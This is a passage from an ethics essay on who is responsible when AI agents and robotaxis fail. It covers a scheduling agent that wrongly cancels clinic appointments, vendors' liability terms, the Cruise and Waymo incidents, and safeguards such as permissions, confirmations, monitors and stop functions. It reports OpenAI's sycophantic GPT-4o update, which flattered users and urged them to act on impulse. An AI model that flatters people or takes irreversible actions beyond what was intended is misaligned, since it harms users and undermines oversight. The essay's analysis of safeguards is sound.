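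The last feature is *exit*. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users may stop using its services at any time. A clinic can also cancel its subscription, but if it has dismissed its second receptionist and moved its calendar into the developer's software, leaving could take months. To avoid the agent, the receptionist might have to resign, and the patient would have to find another clinic that offers the same infusions, which might use the same agent. In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) studied tests of new technology on streets, in homes and on online platforms, and concluded that researchers often can't uphold the right to withdraw, or informed consent, without severely altering such tests. Leaving also protects people only from later failures, so a patient who changes clinics doesn't get back an appointment that the agent has already cancelled.

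Each of these features weakens a claim only for the harms it covers, so nobody can add them up into a score. Control over the calendar, for example, does not weaken the clinic's claim if the agent leaks its patient records. The roles also do not always match the features. A physiotherapist who works alone and pays $20 a month for the agent is an operator, but with no lawyer or technician she is hardly better placed than the receptionist. How much a person could lose matters separately. The patient could lose her health and the clinic some fees, so she would have the stronger claim even if both had consented equally.

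### What each could claim from the developer

Before the failure, the clinic could claim settings that let it limit cancellations and an honest account of the mistakes the developer already knew about. It could not reasonably claim a perfect agent at that price. The receptionist could claim a warning when the agent does something unusual and a way to stop it without first finding the manager. She could also object to a design that gives her an impossible task, such as checking 300 changes a day, which would take five hours at a minute each.

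The patient's claim is narrower but stronger. She has no use for settings or manuals, but she can demand that software she knows nothing about be unable to withdraw her treatment before a person has reviewed the change. The clinic owes her this too, but it can provide that review only if the developer has built the product to allow it.

After the failure, the clinic needs a record of the appointments the agent changed and help restoring them. The receptionist has an interest in the same record because it would show that she did not cancel the appointments herself. The patient needs an early infusion more than money. She would normally turn to the clinic first, but if the agent's design made the error likely or hard to reverse, she also has a claim on the developer, whatever notice and compensation the developer turns out to owe.

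A patient whose appointment was not deleted could also have a complaint. Douglas and colleagues distinguish harming people from wronging them, and give the example of a reckless driver who happens to hit nobody. If the developer knew that its agent could empty a calendar and left out a safeguard that was easy to add, it wronged every patient it exposed to that risk, including those whose appointments remained. It doesn't owe compensation to the patients it didn't harm, but they can demand that it add the safeguard.

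### What developers' terms provide

On one view, most of this is irrelevant for anyone who has accepted the terms of service, because the developer warned them that the product makes mistakes and they chose to use it anyway. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, thinks people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is not their doctor or lawyer. She also says OpenAI intends to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user.

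The terms of two leading developers fit that description. OpenAI provides its consumer services "as is", without any warranty that they will be accurate or error-free, and users rely on the output at their sole risk. (Consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.) Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are similar, and users also accept responsibility for all actions the system takes for them. They acknowledge that these actions may contain errors or turn out differently from what they intended.

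In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will conform to its documentation in all important respects, but otherwise provides it "as is". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no warranty about the quality of the output. They require customers to judge whether a person should review the output and to warn their own users to check factual statements.

| Terms | Losses excluded | Most the developer will pay |
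|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumers | Direct and indirect losses | Fees for the past 6 months or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Fees for the past 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
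| Anthropic, businesses | Indirect losses, including lost revenue and data | Fees for the past 12 months, except for certain claims by third parties |

All these limits apply only as far as the law allows. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same exclusion of indirect losses in a January 2026 version of OpenAI's business agreement. Its machine-written summary of that version also gives a 12-month cap.

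A consumer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and a free user at most $100 from either. If the clinic had bought its agent for $500 a month on Anthropic's business terms, the cap would be $6,000. But the clinic might recover much less, because its main loss would be the fees for the missed treatments, and the terms exclude lost revenue.

### Does accepting the terms settle the matter?

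Terms of service can legitimately move some responsibility to the user. Someone who has read that a chatbot invents facts, and then publishes its answer unchecked, has a weak complaint against the developer. The warning is useful because the user has time to check the answer before acting on it.

An agent's actions may leave no such time. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on actions without independently confirming their accuracy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require users of its agents to provide oversight that suits the task, set appropriate limits and review what the agents do. This advice is sensible if an agent pauses before important actions. But the clinic's receptionist could check the cancellations only after the agent had sent them and other patients had taken the places. A developer that assigns oversight to its customers therefore owes them a product they can oversee.

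Acceptance is also weak evidence of what people would have agreed to if they had had a choice. *Exclusion of All Indirect and Consequential Damages* by ConductAtlas counts clauses of this kind on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. The count looks imprecise, since some of the listed examples are about something else. Even so, a customer who dislikes such a clause probably can't avoid it by changing supplier. OpenAI gives consumers 30 days' notice of changes that materially disadvantage them, and those who disagree must stop using the service. Although that choice is fair for an occasional user, it is a poor one for somebody who runs a business on the product.

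Even a free and well-informed customer agrees to less than the clauses suggest. A footballer who accepts the risk of a broken leg from an ordinary tackle hasn't agreed to pay for her own surgery, or to play on a pitch that the club knew was dangerous. Similarly, a customer who accepts that an agent makes mistakes hasn't given up compensation for them, and even giving it up wouldn't permit the developer to skip a cheap safeguard. A limit on liability may determine what a court will award, but not how carefully the developer ought to have designed the product.

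### Can anyone consent to failures that nobody can describe?

Van de Poel noted that informed consent requires information, and the clinic's manager lacked it. A patient in a drug trial can usually learn which side effects are possible, even if their probabilities are uncertain. The manager could not have read about the holiday error, because nobody had seen it yet. A general warning that actions may contain errors would have been true, but it would not have distinguished one misspelt name from 40 lost treatments.

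Martin and Schinzinger suggested a substitute for individual consent. Developers would publish the information a rational person would need, and a group with similar interests and exposure to the risk would consent on everyone's behalf. For the clinic, the group might be a patients' association. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would again give each member a veto, but if a majority were enough, the outvoted members would not have consented. He thinks a majority decision may still be a good way to respect people's autonomy, but doubts that it is informed consent.

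People can, however, consent to an unknown failure if they know how bad it can get. You might agree to a surprise trip if you knew you would be home by Sunday and pay no more than $200. Suppose the developer had told the clinic that its agent could cancel at most three appointments a day, and that ordinary software enforced this limit. The manager still could not have predicted the holiday error, but he could have judged the risk, knowing that it could affect no more than nine appointments between Friday and Sunday.

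Containment therefore reduces harm and also makes meaningful consent possible. But the consent covers only the risks that the containment limits. A manager who knows that cancellations are capped still doesn't know how likely the agent is to send one patient's diagnosis to another. Where a developer can neither describe a kind of failure nor limit it, a signature shows at most that the customer was willing to trust the developer, which gives the developer more reason to be careful.

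### Contracts between developers and expert operators

The case for letting the parties decide is much better when the customer is an experienced business. Suppose the agent costs $6,000 a year, and its mistakes would cost a typical clinic another $4,000. If the developer had to cover these losses, it would charge about $10,000. A clinic that can prevent nearly all of them by spending $1,000 on checks does better under the cheaper contract, which costs it about $7,000 in all. Forbidding that contract would raise the clinic's costs without making anyone safer. The clinic also knows things the developer doesn't, such as which patients can safely wait a week.

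In Britain, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, suppliers often promise to follow good industry practice but don't guarantee what an agent does, leaving the customer with the risk of its output. Good practice might include testing before release, starting with tightly restricted agents, logging incidents and documenting known limitations. An expert operator can reasonably accept these terms, paying for a careful process and dealing with the remaining mistakes itself.

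Freedom of contract justifies the result only if the operator knew roughly what it was buying. If the developer had seen its agent empty calendars in tests and kept quiet, the clinic's signature would not excuse the developer. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement partly reflects this, since neither the cap nor the exclusion of indirect losses applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's business terms apply the cap to negligence and strict product liability, even if the damage was foreseeable. The limits in both agreements also protect the customer, but the developer gains more from them because an agent working inside a clinic is much more likely to damage the clinic than the clinic is to damage the developer.

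### Why the contract does not bind strangers

None of this affects the patient's claim to protection. That claim is hers, so the clinic can't give it up in exchange for a lower subscription fee, any more than two neighbours can agree that one of them may flood a third neighbour's cellar. If the clinic had told her about the agent and offered to book her treatments by hand instead, she might have chosen to accept some of the risk, but her consent would cover only what the clinic had told her.

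The business agreements provide for claims by outsiders. OpenAI's agreement requires a customer that builds an application on its models to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to that application. If the clinic had built its own scheduling agent on OpenAI's models and the patient had won $20,000 from OpenAI, the clinic might have to reimburse OpenAI, but the patient would keep her money. The clause determines which company pays, and it would be unnecessary if the contract could cancel the patient's claim.

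An operator can't simply blame its supplier either. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that people could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, although the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. Whether the injured person has a claim is a separate question from how the law should divide such losses between developers and operators.

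Legislators can also create duties to the public that no private contract can remove. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill that two American senators announced in October 2026. The bill could expose builders and operators of AI agents to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack other systems.

### Goodin's argument from vulnerability

*Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, offers a reason why the developer may owe the patient more than it owes everyone, even if she has no contract with it. Most people think they have special duties to their children, friends and clients, and to anyone they have made a promise to. Goodin argues that these duties arise because one person's interests depend heavily on what another person does. Someone who receives a promise, for example, may have arranged her plans around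 it. He rejects the usual explanation, that people take on these duties voluntarily, because nobody chooses their parents or siblings, and a father owes his child care even if he never planned to have one.

Goodin concludes that people have special responsibilities to protect those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions and choices. If the duty comes from vulnerability, it can hold between strangers, vary in degree, and depend on who is in a position to help. The clinic's patient is vulnerable to both the clinic and the developer, and each has a duty that matches what it can do for her. The clinic knows her and can phone her, while only the developer can decide whether the agent is able to cancel 40 treatments without asking anyone.

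On this view, a disclaimer reduces the developer's duty only if it makes people less dependent on the product, for example by persuading the clinic to keep a paper calendar. The argument also makes no exception for people who carelessly made themselves dependent. This seems too generous to a clinic that ignored clear warnings. The clinic's consent and control are good reasons to reduce its own claim, but not the patient's.

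Douglas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from republican political theory, which is concerned with *domination*, or power over people who have no say in how it is used. They argue that people who can't make decisions about an AI system are at risk of domination by those who can, and that the decision-makers are responsible for the risks they impose. This adds to Goodin's account because a kind and careful developer might protect the patient well while leaving her entirely dependent on its goodwill. To be free of domination, she would also need some influence, such as a right to insist that a person handle her appointments.

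### Does this ask too much of developers?

One objection is that a successful developer would have special duties to millions of people. Parents can devote themselves to a child because they have few children, but a company can't care for ten million patients in that way. If every new customer brought more duties, the most useful products would be the hardest to offer.

The objection is right about individual care but not about design. Suppose 20,000 clinics use the scheduling agent and each has 500 patients. Building an approval step for cancellations might cost the developer $1 million, or ten cents for each of the ten million patients. Phoning every patient to ask how a missed infusion would affect them might cost $5 a call, or $50 million, and the clinics already know the answers. The developer owes the patients the approval step but can leave the phone calls to the clinics. A safeguard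 like the approval step costs less per person as the number of customers grows, so scale can make the duty easier to meet.

The objection is stronger for a general chatbot, because people rely on it in ways that its developer neither invited nor knows about. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. A developer that says this in good faith has less responsibility for a user who secretly replaces her doctor with the chatbot. If the developer learns that many people do this, its responsibility grows, because it can now foresee whom a failure would hurt and do something about it. It still can't owe each of them a doctor's attention.

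People who depend on a system can also be harmed when it is shut down. OpenAI promises consumers advance notice if it discontinues a service, and a refund of anything they have paid for but not used. Anthropic reserves the right to end a service without notice, though it says it will try to give reasonable warning. Either policy is fine for someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners. But if the clinic no longer has anyone who can run its calendar by hand, a sudden shutdown of the agent could cause patients to miss as many treatments as the original mistake did.

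## When is stopping the wrong way to fail?

Stopping a system, such as the clinic's scheduling agent, often ends one danger and creates another. Which state is safe depends on the situation, and a system that has just failed may misjudge it. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi moved in 2023 when it should have stayed still, and in 2025 stopped Waymo robotaxis blocked an ambulance and fire crews.

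### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one was waiting at a red light with no passengers, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi accelerated while she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of its way by the time it arrived. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan's driver hit her, which threw her in front of the robotaxi, and then fled.

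Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timing from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crossing |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 19 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
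| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A spinning wheel triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but it sent the brake command about half a second later. Its worst error was moving again after it had stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company had designed its cars to either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on the type of impact. The software wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no reason to move, but an error in its map also contributed.

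The Cruise car dragged a woman trapped underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, seriously injuring her. It might have continued for 100 feet, but her body held the car back and made a wheel spin, which triggered a separate safety measure. Exponent, the engineering firm that Cruise hired, found no broken hardware or software, but the design could not handle a person under the car.

After trouble, a driverless car seeks a stopped state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the standard behind this term defines it only as a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option. Pulling over is usually sensible, since a car left in traffic can cause a second crash. But it is safe only if nobody is in the way or underneath, and the collision had put that in doubt. The software had been losing track of a pedestrian a few feet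 away, and the car had then hit something that the software was programmed to treat as a possible person. The car still moved on the basis of the software's own reading of the collision, but a fallback should not depend on a fact that the failure has made uncertain.

Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Cruise's staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" for the idea that the car should have kept track of the woman. But anticipating the danger only required knowing that someone hit by a car can end up under it, not foreseeing the Nissan.

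### What Cruise told the regulators

Remote workers in Arizona saw and heard the crash within seconds, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else working for Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander made the call. Cruise first labelled the crash a minor collision.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company met the federal road safety agency (NHTSA), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and city officials. Staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Summarizing the findings of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it had hired, Cruise acknowledged that a poor internet connection probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. Cruise staff did not point out the dragging, though Koopman notes that city officials saw the full video and that the dragging was discussed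 in their meeting. Journalists got a shorter video that ended at the moment of impact.

Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, the DMV said, the company had not told it about the dragging. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. On 2 November it finally described the dragging to NHTSA in writing and recalled the software in 950 cars, though in the recall notice it still used the phrase "pulling the individual forward".

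Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, was harsher about the company's treatment of the press. He concluded that Cruise had misled the public, and that this became intentional at some point because the company knew its first statement was incomplete and decided not to correct it.

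Whatever the motive, the omission also hid a continuing danger. A regulator who knew only that a human driver had knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi would have seen a freak accident. The dragging revealed a flaw in the robotaxi's software, and other cars running the same software were still carrying passengers.

### When should a car pull over?

The recall changed the software so that, in the same crash, the car would have stayed where it was. That doesn't mean a car should never move after a collision. Let *p* be the probability that someone is trapped under the car. If the car moves, the expected harm is *p* times the harm of dragging a person. If it stays, it blocks the road, but this only counts as a cost when nobody is trapped, because otherwise the car has to stay for the rescue anyway. Pulling over therefore makes sense only if

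*p* × harm of moving < (1 − *p*) × harm of blocking the road

Suppose dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the road. Then *p* must be below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Cruise estimated that its flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. This rate can't be compared directly with 0.1%, because it counts miles driven on empty roads, whereas *p* is the probability that someone is trapped when the car has just hit something that may be a person. The rate also isn't very reassuring for a large fleet. By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles on their own, and over 100 million miles a fleet with Cruise's flaw would have between one and ten such collisions on average.

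The car also has to estimate *p* with the same software that may have misread the collision, so the correction from the lifeboat argument applies. Suppose the software reports a side impact, which almost never leaves anyone trapped. If one such report in 50 is wrong, and one in ten of the wrong reports hides a trapped person, *p* is at least 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%. That is twice the limit, so the car should stay put even though moving would be safe if the report were right.

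A car can also wait briefly and ask a remote worker for help. If blocking the road for an hour counts as 1, a ten-second wait counts as about 0.003. If the worker can answer in that time and will spot a trapped person, waiting is better than moving at once unless *p* is below about 3 in a million. Koopman also recommends a short wait for remote help after a collision, despite public pressure on robotaxi companies to keep traffic moving.

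Hansson's objection to expected outcomes applies to this rule too, since delays to enough commuters would outweigh any harm to the woman. A designer could meet this objection by counting the harm of a blocked road only when it threatens someone's life or health. An ambulance behind the car, for example, might raise that harm from 1 to 100, which would raise the limit for *p* from 0.1% to about 9%.

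### Waymo's cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it could cross, and waited in place for an answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, that it had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent so many requests at once that the remote staff fell behind.

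Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services alongside the DMV, that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though Waymo noted that this total includes some ordinary traffic delays. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

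In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), San Francisco's emergency services described how stalled Waymo cars hindered them during a power cut. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third before more crews could get in. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The city admitted it could not fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. It also thought its records missed many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than recording them.

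A check that works on most days can fail in an emergency, as some invented numbers show. If a remote worker needs 30 seconds per request, she can handle 120 an hour. Seven workers are enough for 829 cars that each ask once an hour, but if a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 83. Waymo's fallback depended on someone being free to answer, which a citywide power cut made unlikely. Cruise's car had likewise relied on something that the emergency had made doubtful.

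Smith has argued for years that a car that merely pauses in a live lane has not reached a minimal risk condition. He adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so a company may have to free particular cars first instead of treating each car separately. A parking space would have been a better safe state. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, but this would have been easier earlier, when the streets were clearer. Waymo had some warning, since dispatchers were calling its hotline from about 3 p.m., almost three hours before it suspended the service. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called five times and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

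### What changed after the power cut

Waymo told the Commission that it now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and that it can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. It saw no need for new rules after the incident. The city disagreed and asked the Commission and the DMV to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with fleet size and to test those plans with local agencies.

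Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative first declined to tell the Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company released its count of stops three weeks later. Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, noted that the company still would not reveal how many remote workers it had for each car or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. Outsiders need to know the number of remote workers per car to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

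The DMV and the Commission both looked into the incident. The DMV was already working on new rules for driverless cars, which it adopted in 2026. Companies must now answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*) and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order (KTVU, *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*). The California Legislature also considered a bill that would generally give companies five minutes to move a car that blocks the road, or 30 minutes if it needs staff or a tow truck. The bill was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August, according to Conklin's (2026) *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*.

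Stalled cars remained a problem. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards in July 2026, after Waymo's cars had contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November the cars blocked junctions again because of floods. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Whether or not the recall's software update made the cars more hesitant, a developer that changes a system to prevent unsafe movement has to check that the change doesn't make it more likely to stop when it shouldn't.

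Stopping does the least harm before a trip begins. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026 after trouble in construction zones. The order inconveniences passengers, but it keeps Waymo's cars from stalling on the freeway.

### When is it fair to hand control to a person?

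Cruise and Waymo both had people on call for situations the software could not handle. Calling a person does not make the car safe, because harm can happen before she responds. She has to notice the request, understand the situation, decide and act, and she may first have to finish with another car. If she needs ten seconds, a car going 25 mph will travel almost 370 feet before she acts. The system therefore needs to reach a state in which it can wait safely before it hands over to her.

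Cruise's car was briefly in such a state when it was standing still, and emergency workers later asked the remote staff to keep it there. But it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, so the staff who connected a few seconds later could not prevent the dragging. Waymo's cars did wait for an answer, but in places where waiting was harmful. A handover would have worked for Cruise if its car had waited, and for Waymo if its cars had parked first.

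The person also needs the right information. If Cruise's car had asked for permission to pull over and reported only a side impact, a remote worker might well have agreed. But the video showed the woman on the bonnet. A fair request therefore includes the evidence, the system's conclusion and uncertainties, and what will happen if nobody answers. The worker needs real authority too. Smith speculates that during the power cut Waymo's remote staff may have been able to reach the cars but unable to suggest anything the cars would accept.

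The same conditions apply in an office. Suppose an accounting agent discovers at 4:55 p.m. that it may have the wrong bank details for 200 employees, whose wages must be submitted by 5 p.m. Stopping would leave everyone unpaid, while continuing might send the money to strangers. If the agent asks an accountant to decide, she has a second and a half per employee. If it had checked the details that morning and shown her the 12 that had changed, she could have phoned those people and paid everyone on time. A design that leaves her five minutes mainly makes her the person to blame, a role researchers call a *moral crumple zone*.

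Some of the people who take over never agreed to the job. In San Francisco, firefighters and police officers had to move stalled robotaxis. At the March hearing, Waymo accepted that companies relied too much on first responders, and Smith thinks cities are in effect subsidising the industry. Firefighters should know how to move a robotaxi, just as they should know how to cut someone out of a crashed car. But a company that counts on them to clear its stalled cars saves money on staff at the expense of people waiting for a fire engine.

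### Switching off a service that people depend on

Switching off a chatbot can harm people who have built their work or habits around it. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some users had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing responses. OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

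On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing it on any given day. OpenAI said it had used the complaints to improve the personality of newer models and had given users more control over how those models sound. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other software to OpenAI's models.

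OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as a response to a failure, so it had time to plan. It had no duty to keep GPT-4o available forever, since maintaining old models takes money and staff, and a model that flatters people may be a bad one to keep. But the small share of remaining users doesn't determine what OpenAI owed them. If a service has 100 million users a day, 0.1% is 100,000 people, and the last to leave probably include many who find leaving hardest. On Goodin's view, their dependence gives the developer a special responsibility towards them.

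Users who lose a model need different things from its developer. A novelist who brainstorms with GPT-4o can try out a replacement in two weeks, so the notice in January may have been enough for her. A small firm that has tested hundreds of standard prompts on the model could need months. For someone who talks to it every evening because he is lonely, more notice may only postpone the loss. It would help him more if the developer let him use both models for a while and suggested other sources of company. Above all, the developer should not have encouraged him to rely on a product that it might withdraw.

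Whether people pay is a poor guide to how much they need this help. In August 2025 subscribers got GPT-4o back and free users did not, although a free user may have depended on it just as much. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers large organisations and universities some older models for a limited transition period. Developers can reasonably charge for a model that is expensive to run, but a few free weeks to adapt would cost far less than permanent access. People who can't afford a subscription may also find it hardest to replace what they lose.

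If a model is dangerous, giving users long notice before shutting it down could be worse than giving none. Imagine that a chatbot turns out to recommend harmful doses of a common medicine, while thousands of people use it to write letters and plan lessons. Leaving it on for another month would put patients at risk, but switching it off overnight would disrupt everyone else. If medical questions can be blocked reliably, the developer could block them at once and keep the rest running until people have found a replacement. Similarly, the clinic's developer could stop the agent from cancelling appointments but leave the calendar readable, so that the receptionist would still know whom to expect on Monday morning.

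## What must be built so that damage can be contained and undone?

The clinic's developer can block cancellations and keep the calendar readable only if it gave the agent separate permissions for cancelling and reading. Most other measures that limit damage must also be in place before the failure. Few of them are specific to AI, but an agent often uses the same accounts and storage as its safeguards, so one mistake can damage the safeguards too.

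### Narrow permissions

An agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early program for carrying out the actions that a language model proposes. In one example, an email assistant may read messages but not send them. A user might accept the risk that an agent delivers a pizza to the wrong address, but refuse it access to her bank account. The program therefore looks for the name of a service in the user's request and allows access only to that service.

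Narrow permissions make an agent less useful. Patil and colleagues note that an agent with no login details would be safe but could do very little. Milder limits still interrupt the work when a task needs access that nobody expected. Progent, a tool reviewed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), checks each action against predefined rules, which it can tighten automatically but can loosen only with approval. This makes sense because a delay from an overly tight rule is less harmful than the loss of a firm's records, which an overly loose rule could allow.

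An agent can do irreversible damage without exceeding its permissions. For example, an agent with permission to delete old invoices can delete the ones that the tax office will ask for next month. If an agent can read patient files and send messages to strangers, it can leak a diagnosis. Nothing done afterwards can make the diagnosis secret again, so restricting permissions is the most important safeguard for confidential data.

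### Confirmation before irreversible actions

Asking a person to approve every action would defeat the purpose of an agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether a later action could make up for them fully, partly or not at all. Actions in the last group need explicit authorisation. For the clinic's agent, a wrong note in the calendar is fully reversible. Moving an appointment is only partly reversible, because the patient may already have rearranged her day. Texting her test results to the wrong number can't be reversed.

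The receptionist would need five hours a day to check 300 changes. If only 6 are irreversible, she can check those in six minutes, and she is more likely to read 6 carefully than 300.

Patil and colleagues argue that it is often better to check the results of an agent's work than to review its code beforehand, because the code is harder to understand. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of reading the recipe, though they accept that checking the process may be better for an audit report. Checking afterwards works only if the person can still undo the result, and she can't undo an email that has reached the wrong client. For such cases they suggest a *dry run*, which previews what an action would change before it takes effect.

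A delay can help too. If the clinic's agent had held its cancellations until 9 a.m. on the next working day, the receptionist could have caught all 40 before any patient heard of them. However, slots that really are free would take longer to fill. Neither a delay nor a confirmation helps if the person approves the mistake, which is likely when the request reads "update calendar" instead of "cancel 40 treatments".

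### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, developers give a new version to a few people first, and they monitor it for problems during that period. OpenAI did both in April 2025 and still released a bad update to its GPT-4o model to all ChatGPT users. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also reinforced users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

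Before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. People often like flattery, so their approval was poor evidence that the model wasn't flattering them. The training had the same weakness because it also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the problem.

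OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the flawed version in those few days.

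The rollback worked because OpenAI had kept the old version and ran the model on its own computers. It could not undo what people had done in the meantime. If someone had resigned with the model's encouragement, for example, restoring the old version of GPT-4o would not reverse the resignation. OpenAI said that in future it would treat such behaviour in a model as a reason to block its release, and that it might add a test phase for volunteers.

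Monitoring an agent is easier in one respect, because software can count its actions, but the alarms are often false. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 2 are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will produce about 100 false alarms a day and about 2 real ones. Staff will soon stop reading them. A simple limit can do better if the developer or operator knows what is normal. For example, if a clinic usually cancels three appointments a day, a daily limit could catch an agent that cancels 40.

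Recovery needs to be fast because people act on whatever the agent has done. An hour after the clinic's failure, the staff might only have had to restore the old appointments, but by Monday, 25 other patients had accepted those slots.

### A stop function

A stop function should halt the model, withdraw the agent's login details and cancel its waiting tasks. Otherwise, any emails the agent had scheduled for the evening, or a payment it had left waiting at the bank, would still go ahead. The function also needs to work when the agent is busy or no longer follows instructions.

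How much damage even a good stop switch prevents depends on how fast someone uses it. If an agent changes 50 records a second and the user needs 20 seconds to notice and react, 1,000 records will be wrong by the time it stops. A limit of one change a second would reduce that to 20.

Stopping also leaves work unfinished. If a payroll agent stops after paying 120 of 200 employees, the accountant needs to know which 120, or she may pay some people twice and others not at all. The safe state depends on the task, as the robotaxi cases showed, so the developer has to choose it before anyone presses the stop button.

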